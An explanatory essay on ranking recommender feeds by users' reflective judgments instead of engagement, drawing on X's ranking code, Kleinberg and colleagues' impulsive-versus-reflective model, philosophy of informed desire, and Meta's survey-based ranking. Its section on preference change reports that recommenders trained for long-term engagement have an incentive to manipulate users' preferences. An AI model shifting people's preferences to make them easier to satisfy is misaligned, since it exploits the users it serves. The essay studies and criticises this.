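# Optimizing recommender systems for users' informed, deliberative judgments

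## What it means to recommend by informed, deliberative judgment

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Social networks, video and music services, news apps and online shops all use recommender systems. Unlike search engines, they mostly work without a query. This matters particularly for news, because people cannot search for events they have not heard of, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*.

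Without a query, a recommender system needs other evidence of what the user wants. Most large platforms use engagement, which is behaviour they can record while someone uses the service, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Recommending by informed, deliberative judgment would mean relying on what users conclude about their recommendations once they have the relevant facts and have thought it over. The proposal dates from 2020 and borrows from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the values of the people it serves.

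### How behaviour becomes a feed

X, formerly Twitter, put the code of its current "For You" feed online in January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the documentation, X (2026) describes the steps. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows, and adds posts from the rest of the platform that a model matches to the user's past engagement. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies language models, then takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. They range from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up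 the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. After some adjustments, such as preventing one author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect ranking. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A clip of two people arguing has a 5% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35. A cooking video has a 20% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and no chance of a report, so it scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The argument ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the cooking video.

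X is typical in this. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that the core of a ranking algorithm is usually a weighted sum of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of other terms added. Companies have a commercial reason to rank this way. In 2020 experiments that gave some users a roughly chronological feed, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The ordinary feeds also used signals besides engagement, so the difference is not due to engagement alone. Platforms also care about retention, which is whether users return over a stated period, and Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement raises it.

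A feed that learns from watch time gives people what they want only if what they watch reflects what they want. It relies on the economic idea of revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from what a person does. Frey, Benesch and Stutzer (2005), in the working paper *Does Watching TV Make Us Happy?*, spell out the inference for television: viewers are free to switch off and know best what they enjoy, so if they watch a great deal, it must be doing them a great deal of good. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls behaviour a useful but imperfect proxy for what users want, need or value.

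Platforms have long known that some behaviour is better evidence of what users want than other behaviour. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time, and reported fewer clicks at first but better retention later. X's formula includes the chance that a user will press "not interested", which is close to saying outright that they dislike something. But watch time and "not interested" presses are both still records of what people do while using the product.

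### The 2020 proposal

Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell argued for a different source of evidence in *What are you optimizing for?*, a paper for a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning. A 2021 preprint added Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon as authors. Most of the paper is about how companies repair recommenders in practice. Someone notices a problem such as clickbait, people label examples of it, and engineers train a classifier on the labels and adjust the ranking. Stray and colleagues object that this deals with problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and favours problems that designers encounter themselves. They suggest four broader directions, the last of which is to design around "informed, deliberative judgment" (section 3.4).

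The central claim of Section 3.4 is that "informed, deliberative, and perhaps retrospective evaluations" are of higher quality than immediate ones. It cites similar arguments from three fields. The first is coherent extrapolated volition, an idea from AI alignment that a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The second is reflective equilibrium, from political philosophy, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. The third is moral case deliberation, from bioethics, in which clinicians work through a real case in a structured discussion. All three support the value of information and careful thought but have much less to do with looking back, which may explain the "perhaps" before "retrospective".

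Stray and colleagues write that many people report watching more television than they endorse afterwards, and that some social media users behave similarly. They connect this with the slogan "time well spent" and with a general weakness of AI metrics, their tendency to favour short-term outcomes over long-term ones.

For the television claim they cite the published version of the study by Frey, Benesch and Stutzer (2007), which supports it less directly than the citation suggests. The working paper uses a survey of about 42,000 people in 22 European countries. After adjustment for income, age, employment and other factors, people who watched more than two and a half hours on a weekday rated their life satisfaction 0.20 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who watched less than half an hour. The analysis uses no question about regret. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy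 people may simply watch more, so they looked at employees with flexible hours, who should lose most from watching because they could have worked instead. In this group, those who watched half an hour or more scored 0.36 to 0.41 points lower than the lightest viewers, while among employees with little say over their hours there was no gap. That pattern fits their explanation but does not prove it. The closest evidence on endorsement is a figure they take from the psychologists Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, that 40% of American adults and 70% of teenagers admit to watching too much. Frey and colleagues call the figure anecdotal, but it is enough to show that many people disapprove of their own viewing. It does not settle whether that disapproval deserves more weight than the viewing, and section 3.4 does not argue the point at length.

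The section proposes that a platform show users an overview of the past month, covering what it had recommended and how they had used the platform. It would ask them to take some time over this, and only then ask how happy they were with the month or how well it had matched their goals. The paper reports no trial of the idea and gives no algorithm for it. A real system would need an algorithm to turn a single rating, which may cover thousands of items, into a score for the next video.

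*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an earlier essay by Vendrov and Nixon, came a little closer to an answer. They wanted recommenders to serve what users would want with more information and more time to deliberate. Their version of the monthly summary shows users how their time was divided between, say, politics, sports and educational material, and lets them set the division they would prefer. The recommender then steers towards that division. This target is easier to act on than a rating of happiness, but it only captures wishes that fit the categories on the screen.

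Stray and colleagues add that the technology industry has made some use of versions of their idea, under the name "the regret test". The name comes from the writer Nir Eyal, who explains in *Ask a Behavioral Scientist* that a company should ask a representative sample of people whether they would still take an action if they knew everything the product's designer knows. If they would regret it, the company should leave the feature out. People taking the test are therefore mostly looking ahead, before launch, with better information than users normally have. Eyal also suggests regular check-ins with existing users, which are closer to the monthly review.

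### Four readings of one user

Lena, an invented user, spends an hour watching argument clips, short videos of strangers shouting at each other about politics. Her revealed preference is for these clips, and a formula like X's will recommend more of them.

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. The term covers both quick answers and carefully considered ones. After one clip, the app asks Lena whether it was worth her time, and she takes a second to tap yes. Platforms treat such taps as requests for more of the same. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) also uses the term for whole news feeds that young adults in the United States designed for imagined people while reasoning through the trade-offs.

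At the end of the month the app tells Lena that she has spent twenty-six hours on argument clips, and she regrets it. This is a retrospective judgment, a person's evaluation of an experience after it has ended. It does not contradict the tap. One clip can be worth four minutes while four hundred of them are not worth twenty-six hours, and no question about a single clip would have brought that out. (The tap was itself a small retrospective judgment, since the clip was over. "Stated" describes how the platform got the answer and "retrospective" describes when, so one answer can be both.)

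A reflective preference is what a person wants after considering their goals and relevant information, and it is the target of an informed, deliberative judgment. Lena thinks about the clips over the weekend and settles on half an hour a week, because she wants to follow politics and they show her what people are angry about. Then a friend sends her an article reporting that the channel cuts out the calmer speaker's replies. Now she wants none of the clips, and she also takes back the yes she gave on Tuesday. Half an hour a week looked like her reflective preference until she read the article. Another article next month could change her mind again, so a platform can approach a reflective preference but can hardly be certain that it has found it.

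Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) include this changeability in their definition of reflective preferences. Unlike stated preferences, these can't simply be produced on demand, but emerge as people keep considering their goals, their values and how they want a feed to use their time. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts, *Compass*, shows users a summary of what they have been watching from time to time and suggests preferences they might want to set.

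### Informed, deliberate, after the fact

Lena's story combines information, deliberation and hindsight, but each can occur without the other two. If the app had labelled the clip to say that the channel edits out replies, and Lena had swiped past in half a second, she would have been informed, but she would not have deliberated and would have had nothing yet to look back on. If she had spent half an hour on the day she joined working out what she wanted from the feed, and had asked for political argument, she would have deliberated without having seen the clips or knowing how the channel makes them. And if she were asked at the end of the month whether she had enjoyed herself, and tapped a frowning face just to close the box, she would have looked back without deliberating or being informed.

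Proposals that sound alike require different combinations. Eyal's test is mainly about information. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a theoretical paper on how AI systems change people's preferences, defines "reflective endorsement" almost entirely by hindsight. It assesses the whole course of a person's use, τ, by the preferences the person has at the end, θ_T. The measure, D_refl(τ; θ_T), is high when the person would by then prefer a readily available variation on that course, and low when they stand by it. The paper notes that the result depends on the chosen end date. A further difficulty is that the definition doesn't require the later Lena to be better informed than the earlier one, and a year of argument clips might lead her to approve of argument clips.

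The monthly review in section 3.4 requires all three, although the wording varies from "informed, deliberative judgment" in the heading to "informed, retrospective feedback" in the sentence that introduces the remedy. How informed the feedback is depends on what the summary includes. A summary of hours and topics would have led Lena to her regret, but it would not have shown her the missing replies, and a platform may not know about those either.

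### Long-term user value

In March 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, published guidance for companies and lawmakers based on a closely related idea. Its paper *Long-Term User Value* defines the term as the aim of aligning a recommender's design with outcomes that prioritise users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". This goal does not include hindsight, and the definition is meant to let each platform choose its own method.

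The institute is more specific about evidence. It gives priority to the preferences users set through controls and settings, which it calls the most robust source where they exist. Only a fraction of users touch these controls, so a platform can fall back on the accounts people choose to follow. Surveys can represent the whole user base but reach only a small part of it. For users who have supplied neither explicit preferences nor survey answers, the institute accepts predictions extrapolated from people who have. It also allows for small groups that deliberate at length on behalf of everyone else. High predicted engagement alone is not sufficient evidence.

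This order follows how directly users have expressed themselves, which is not quite the same as how much they have thought. Someone may use a control to mute a word in a fit of irritation, but consider a survey question for several minutes before answering. The parent report, *Better Feeds*, proposes that every platform offer at least one recommender that serves long-term user value and make such a system the default for minors. If lawmakers took up this proposal, the distinction between direct expression and careful thought would matter in practice.

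Hindsight is still useful as a check. The Knight-Georgetown Institute treats it as a sign that a platform's design is failing users if meaningful numbers of them regret their time there or report a loss of self-control. It recommends external surveys of regret to test whether a platform optimises for long-term preference. Such a survey would detect Lena's regret about her twenty-six hours, but if her friend had never sent the article, it would find nothing wrong with her half hour a week.

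## Why behaviour can mislead, and whether reflection deserves more weight

The case for recommending by reflective preference rests on the premises that what people do on a platform differs from what they would want on reflection, and that the reflective preference should take priority where the two differ. If both premises are true, a company that wants to serve its users should build a recommender that follows their reflective preferences wherever it can identify them.

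Field studies have found gaps between engagement and what users say they want. There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a company could close these gaps just by having better priorities, even though a natural explanation for them is that companies put advertising revenue first.

### A platform that means well

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest sits by a bowl of potato chips and soon eats nearly all of them. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, although the guest may have been hoping somebody would take it away. The platform in their model also means well, ignoring advertising revenue and trying only to make its users better off. But it cannot observe how well off they are, so it goes by how long they stay.

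The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, which the paper calls system 1 and system 2. The user consumes items one after another, and four quantities describe the session:

- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
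- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it wants more.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time an item takes.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants more. Impulse makes no difference here, because the user would carry on anyway. The chance of having had enough is 1−q after each item, so this phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each is worth v−W more than the alternative. In the second phase the reflective self has had enough and gets nothing from further items, but the user can leave only when impulse lets go. The chance of at least one extra item is p, of at least two p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1−p) extra items on average. Each of them costs the user W. Together the phases give:

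expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows its own weakness. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away. With W = 1 and v = 1.5, the formulas give these results:

| p | q | Expected length (items) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
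| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 5/6 | 6 | 3 |

Suppose the platform starts with p = 0 and q = 0.8. Raising p to 0.5 lengthens sessions from five items to six, but the user loses 1 unit of utility. Raising q to 5/6 lengthens sessions by the same amount, and the user gains half a unit. A platform that records only session length cannot tell the two changes apart, however much it cares about its users.

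If the platform keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until p reaches 5/7 (about 0.71), at which point they last seven and a half items and the user gains nothing from them. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". This would look baffling in the platform's data, since engagement had been rising until the day the user left.

In this model, whether users come back is better evidence of their welfare than how long they stay, because they return only if they expect to gain. This depends on users correctly predicting how their own sessions will go. Someone who believes that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.75 will expect to gain 1.5, and so will keep returning despite losing 0.5 on average. High retention among such users would not show that the platform was doing them good.

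An item that is hard to stop watching may also be a good one, so moreishness is not always harmful. Suppose that v rises with p, as v = 1.5 + 0.8p, and that q stays at 0.8. Utility then rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to a peak of 3.5 at p = 0.5, where sessions last six items. A platform that maximises session length will keep raising p to about 0.86, where sessions last nearly eleven items and utility has fallen to zero. Engagement is a good guide to utility only up to p = 0.5, and session lengths do not show where that turning point is.

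Real platforms record far more than session length, but much of the extra data may also reflect impulse more than judgment. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less between people. That makes them easier to predict, so a system trained for accurate prediction learns them best. Behaviour can also mislead for reasons other than poor self-control. The paper describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, and a song's popularity varied widely between groups with identical settings. Its quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted its popularity poorly.

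All this establishes that behaviour can mislead a well-meaning platform. How often it does so is a question for measurement.

### Whether users can correct the algorithm themselves

A user who dislikes their feed could try to retrain it by ignoring the tempting items. Shirali (2025) works out what this would take in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In Shirali's model, the user's reflective self decides whether to open an item, the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it, and the algorithm recommends whatever holds the user longest.

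Suppose a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. If they open everything, an algorithm that maximizes watch time will not show the rewarding one. To change that, they must open the tempting video less than 40% of the time, so that it averages less than four minutes per recommendation. Each time they skip it, they lose whatever enjoyment it would have given them, and they benefit only later, once the algorithm has identified what kind of user they are. Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm if they plan further ahead than a critical horizon, and otherwise end up serving its objective.

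The horizon over which users must plan can be long, but a small signal that takes the user some effort, such as an extra click on a button with no other benefit, shortens it considerably. The gap between behaviour and reflection therefore depends partly on design. If the platform gives people an easy way to object, they can make their behaviour a better guide to what they want, though they still need some of the foresight that people tend to lose when they act on impulse.

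### Why an informed judgment might count for more

Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's "actual" preferences, and their results depend on this assumption. The results would change if the pleasure of watching on impulse also counted. If that pleasure were worth 1 per item, the same as the value of spending the time elsewhere, the second phase would not leave the user worse off, and a p of 0.75 would be harmless.

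Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. Replacing clicks with considered answers does not supply that account, because we would still need to explain why satisfying people's considered preferences would make their lives go better.

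Full-information accounts of a person's good hold that what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart. She does not know that they are incompatible, and marrying him would not benefit her. Conversely, someone who has never tasted pineapple but would love it would benefit from something they have no desire for. The pineapple case resembles a recommender's everyday work, which is often to find things that users do not yet know they would like.

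Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who asked what people prefer when they are fully acquainted with both options. Richard Brandt later asked which desires would survive vivid exposure to the facts. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton refined the approach by imagining A+, a version of person A with complete information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He asked what A+ would want A to want, not what A+ wants (quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*). This difference matters for recommendations because someone who already speaks fluent Spanish has no use for a beginner's lesson, but might well want their beginner self to take it.

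Reflective equilibrium, the process of fitting principles and particular judgments together, provides a different reason to give reflection more weight. Someone thinking about what they want from a feed can consider that they enjoyed last night's clips. They may even give up a principle, such as "I should only watch the news", because the enjoyment seems worth having. Watch time does not record their reasons. A reflective judgment can therefore draw on more than behaviour alone, provided that people know how they have behaved, which the month-end review would tell them.

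### Objections to the ideal judge

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that a person's desires determine their good should want to improve those desires first. Sobel reports that Enoch compares this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct, and it is similarly unclear why desires that determine a person's good should need correcting.

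Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would really be like. The organisers of an ice cream tasting can insist that people clear their palates between flavours without having any view about which flavour should win. This is a good answer for recommendations, because users usually haven't seen the recommended items yet. But it supports information more than deliberation, since on Sobel's account taking time to think helps only as far as it helps people realise what the option is like.

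Information and deliberation can also lead a person to different conclusions. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several ways of idealising a person, including full information, vivid imagination and a long process of reflection and argument. Lena settled on half an hour of argument clips a week after thinking it over, but on none after reading her friend's article. In her case it seems reasonable to prefer the answer based on more facts. When two people know the same facts but think about them differently, there may be no such reason to prefer one answer.

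Connie Rosati raises two further problems in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. First, people may not care what their fully informed selves want. For example, a blunt person's informed self would need empathy to understand how much the bluntness hurts friends, but if the actual person lacks empathy, that self's advice may not move them. Second, an informed self who could fully appreciate very different lives would have to be so changeable that they had no personality of their own on which to base a preference among those lives.

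Norlin answers that both arguments apply to full-information views, not to every informed-desire view. Even Rosati might accept an account that requires only the knowledge a person is capable of having. The proposal for recommenders already fits this weaker requirement when a platform informs an actual user and asks for their opinion, because the advice then comes from someone whose concerns the user shares. A company can't use this defence if it tries to work out what a much better-informed user would conclude.

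Sobel himself had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the full-information approach is unworkable. The writer Gwern outlines part of the argument in *Against utilitarianism*, which considers a judge who learns about possible lives by living them. If the judge lives them in succession, they will know too much to experience the later ones as the person would. If they forget each life before starting the next, they may reach conflicting verdicts. Gwern responds that the judge need not be infallible, and a commenter adds that where informed judges disagree, the two lives may not be comparable. Choosing between tonight's feeds is much easier for a judge than choosing between lives. The objection has more force against judgments about years of use, because a person's tastes and concerns may change a good deal in that time.

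### Whether the reflective self is the real one

Some impulses express real wants. Shirali describes someone who plays calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. If the singer comes on while they are working, they will listen for too long. Later, when they are relaxing, the same songs are just what they want. The impulse to listen at work reflected their real taste, and a recommender that treated their judgment at work as final would not play the songs when they were relaxing. *Constructive Alignment* likewise counts short-term wants for comfort, pleasure or relief as their own layer of preference, alongside goals, identity and values.

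The best reply is that people can approve of their impulses on reflection. The listener can calmly decide that they want to hear the singer after work. Learning this requires a question that allows for different situations, which "how happy were you with last month?" does not. But this reply works only if people judge their own pleasures fairly. Someone brought up to think of rest as laziness might condemn an hour of silly videos that did them good, even after learning more about how they spent the hour.

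Reflective answers can also be aspirational, since people asked about their ideal feed may describe the feed of the person they would like to be. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people try to act consistently with how they see themselves, and reviews evidence that how a question is framed helps produce the answer. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the two figures contain the same information. A platform that asks users what they really want therefore partly shapes the preferences they report.

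Dismissing aspirations as insincere would be a mistake, however. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by treating personal ideals as part of what motivates a person. People can also test an aspiration by trying to live up to it. If Lena asks for documentaries and then skips them for a month, she can think about why. She may decide that she was too tired and wants them at weekends, or that she only liked the idea of them. Either way, her behaviour has improved her judgment. A recommender that stopped recording behaviour to respect reflection would deprive users of some of the best evidence they have about themselves.

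Giving reflection more weight also raises a concern about paternalism. If Lena has settled on half an hour of argument clips a week, and the app stops showing them on a Thursday night when she wants more, it is fair to ask whether it has respected her wishes or overruled them. One answer is that no ranking is neutral between her decision and her impulse, since putting the clips back at the top would favour the impulse. Another is that she set the limit and can withdraw it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' analogy of a host serving chips, they likewise want the host to stop refilling the bowl automatically, not to ban chips.

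These answers work for judgments that users have made and can easily change. They are much weaker when a company predicts what users would decide on reflection and acts on the prediction, because the users haven't made the decision that the company claims to respect. The company may also earn more from one prediction than from another.

### Preferences the recommender has changed

Recommendations change users' preferences, which the argument so far has treated as existing before the recommender starts work. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) models a person's liking for an item as both revealing their taste and changing it, so each recommendation slightly alters it before the next one.

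*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to manipulate users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Training for short-term engagement removes this incentive, but the system can still shift preferences in ways nobody wants. A company's choice of recommender therefore also affects how its users' preferences change.

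A longer paper from the following year, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), shows how large the effect can be with simulated users. A recommender trained without any safeguard scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time of each recommendation, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with. Penalising unwanted preference shifts during training lowered the first score to 5.28 and raised the second to 6.21. Because the users were simulated, these results do not show how much real feeds change real people.

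A recommender may shape users' reflective judgments as well as their behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, warn that methods for aligning AI with human preferences may be unsound if they assume that those preferences stay fixed. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, goes further and argues that recommenders can influence who their users are. After years of use, a person may be judging the feed by standards that it helped to form.

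The problem is at least as serious for behaviour, which goes straight back into the system as training data without anyone checking whether it has changed. The problem is therefore not a reason to favour engagement over reflection, but it does mean that a reflective judgment cannot be the only check on a recommender that influences that judgment.

Another possible check is to compare recommendations with users' initial preferences. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* does this, treating closeness to those preferences as a standard of non-manipulation. Applied strictly, this standard would count coming to love jazz as damage. The 2022 simulations also used a more flexible standard, the preferences users would have developed if recommendations had been random. By that standard, the ordinary recommender scored −1.09 and the penalised one 4.57. This allows tastes to develop,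 but it is not obvious why tastes formed by random recommendations should have special authority.

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that some shaping of people's values is legitimate, as when schools try to teach fairness and self-control, but it requires more than the user's approval. It argues that changes in values should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation and empowering. If a year of argument clips won Lena over, the change would be endorsed but would not meet the evidence requirement as long as she did not know about the missing replies.

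## Asking individual users and predicting their answers

A platform that doesn't trust users' behaviour as a guide to their preferences can ask them what they want to see. But most users never answer surveys, so the platform has to predict what they would have said. Users may also put little more thought into a quick survey answer than into a click.

### What people say about the posts they get

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, their browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order and said, among other things,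 whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less than the recent political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. They also judged the algorithm's political tweets to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, but that extra time is poor evidence that they want its political tweets.

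Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated. These feeds contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but mostly because they had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

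People may like hearing their own side, and asking what they want to see will not remove that preference. Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people of the user's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than racial or religious loyalty. If so, more reflection would not necessarily produce a more balanced feed. Bridging-based ranking tries to correct the imbalance by favouring posts that people on both sides approve of. Milli and colleagues made a smaller change, breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This sharply reduced hostile content without giving users more from their own side.

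The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. A real platform could search many more posts for civil ones from the other side, which users might welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and answering the same questions about twenty tweets may have tired them.

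For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, instead of about particular posts. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed, and the researchers worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They then compared the order of each person's values with the order of the values in their posts, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

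Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.150 with users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. These correlations are weak. They also concern general values, and someone who values tradition may not want to read about it in their feed.

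Epstein and colleagues also found that the posts users liked and reposted tended to match their values. The posts they replied to matched much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, since people reply to things they object to. Code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, which might explain much of the mismatch between the feed and users' values. The study does not test that explanation causally, and its data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, though, a platform could improve its feed considerably by giving replies less weight, without having to survey users.

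Users can also set the weights themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people say how much they wanted their feed to express various values. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds matched people's values and differed substantially from engagement-based feeds.

### From a few answers to a ranking signal

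In the Twitter audit, users rated every tweet the researchers ranked. A platform can't do this, because it has far more posts than anyone could rate and most of its users ignore surveys. It therefore uses the answers it does get to train a proxy model, which predicts the missing ones. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process at Meta, from the wording of the question to a test on a live video feed.

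The first step is to choose whom to ask and about what. Meta's survey appeared at random immediately after videos in the feed, including videos the user had skipped. A survey covering only videos people finished would give the model little information about the ones they disliked. Users rated how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta collected 63,708 answers across 18 countries.

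The next step is to correct for who answered. If 10% of heavy users respond but only 2% of light users do, heavy users will be overrepresented unless the platform counts each light user's answer five times as much. Bakhshi and colleagues estimated each user's chance of responding from age, region, time on the platform and level of activity, then weighted the answers so that respondents resembled users as a whole on these characteristics. Weighting cannot correct for differences that the company did not measure. If people who are fed up with the app close every survey, while people of the same age and activity level who enjoy it answer some, the results will still be too favourable.

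The researchers then trained the proxy model, a logistic regression. It treats "likely" and "very likely" as yes and the two negative answers as no, and leaves out neutral answers. For a given user and video, it combines many pieces of information into a probability p that the user would say yes. Much of that information is behavioural, including the platform's existing predictions of whether the user will like or share the video. The survey therefore supplements engagement data by showing which patterns of engagement tend to go with a yes.

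Finally, the system adjusts the video's ordinary ranking score:

- If p is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus, α.
- If p is below 0.38, it subtracts β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise the score stays the same.

With invented values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a video with p = 0.80 gains 0.1, one with p = 0.50 is unaffected, and one with p = 0.18 loses 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.1. Meta chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would actually get a yes. For the lower threshold, it aimed for 60% of the videos below it to get a no, so the user would not have rejected roughly 40% of the demoted videos.

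Bakhshi and colleagues chose this question after comparing it with "Was this video worth your time?" and "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They built a model that used 28 days of past activity, the current day's activity and other data to predict whether a user would return to watch videos the next day. They then checked whether adding a survey answer improved the prediction.

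| Survey answer added | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Retentive Relevance | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth Your Time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Interest Matching | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. A gain of five percentage points from one answer about one video is large, given how much data about each user the model already had.

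The effect on the live feed was much smaller. In a 14-day experiment, the new ranking raised sessions per user by 0.030 and reduced reported content by 1.36. The paper labels these figures as percentages in one place and percentage points in another, but percentages seem more likely because sessions per user is a count. That would mean three more sessions for every 10,000. The margin of error (±0.026) is almost as large as the increase. The fall in reported content is much clearer (±0.11), and "not interested" presses fell by 2.6, so users seem to have seen fewer videos they objected to.

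In January 2026 Meta described a similar model for Facebook Reels, trained on answers to the question about matching interests. Meta reported that in tests with over 10 million users, the model raised total engagement by 5.2% and also raised retention. Answers to that question had not significantly improved predictions of next-day return, so answers can apparently improve a feed even if they help little in predicting who comes back.

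### Why a likely return is not an endorsement

To answer the question about returning, people predict their own behaviour, which they may not endorse. Lena could truthfully answer "very likely" after an argument clip because she knows she watches such clips every evening, and still wish she didn't.

The survey's timing also discourages reflection. Bakhshi and colleagues put it immediately after the video so that the experience and emotional response would still be fresh, which is sensible for recording a reaction accurately. The survey gives users a thumbnail of the video and five buttons, whereas the month-end review would give them time to think and at least some of the relevant information.

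"Was this video worth your time?" is closer to a reflective question because it asks for an evaluation, though people answer it just as quickly. In Meta's data, the correlation between users' average answers to the two questions about the same type of content was 0.63. It was 0.69 for motivational and educational videos and 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities and fashion. People's expectation that they would come back for celebrity videos thus predicted whether they thought the videos worth watching less well than for motivational and educational ones.

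Both kinds of question are about a single video, so they also don't measure what users think of the feed's overall mix. When young adults compared whole feeds in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, some complained that the engagement-based feed reduced them to a narrow profile based on a few interactions.

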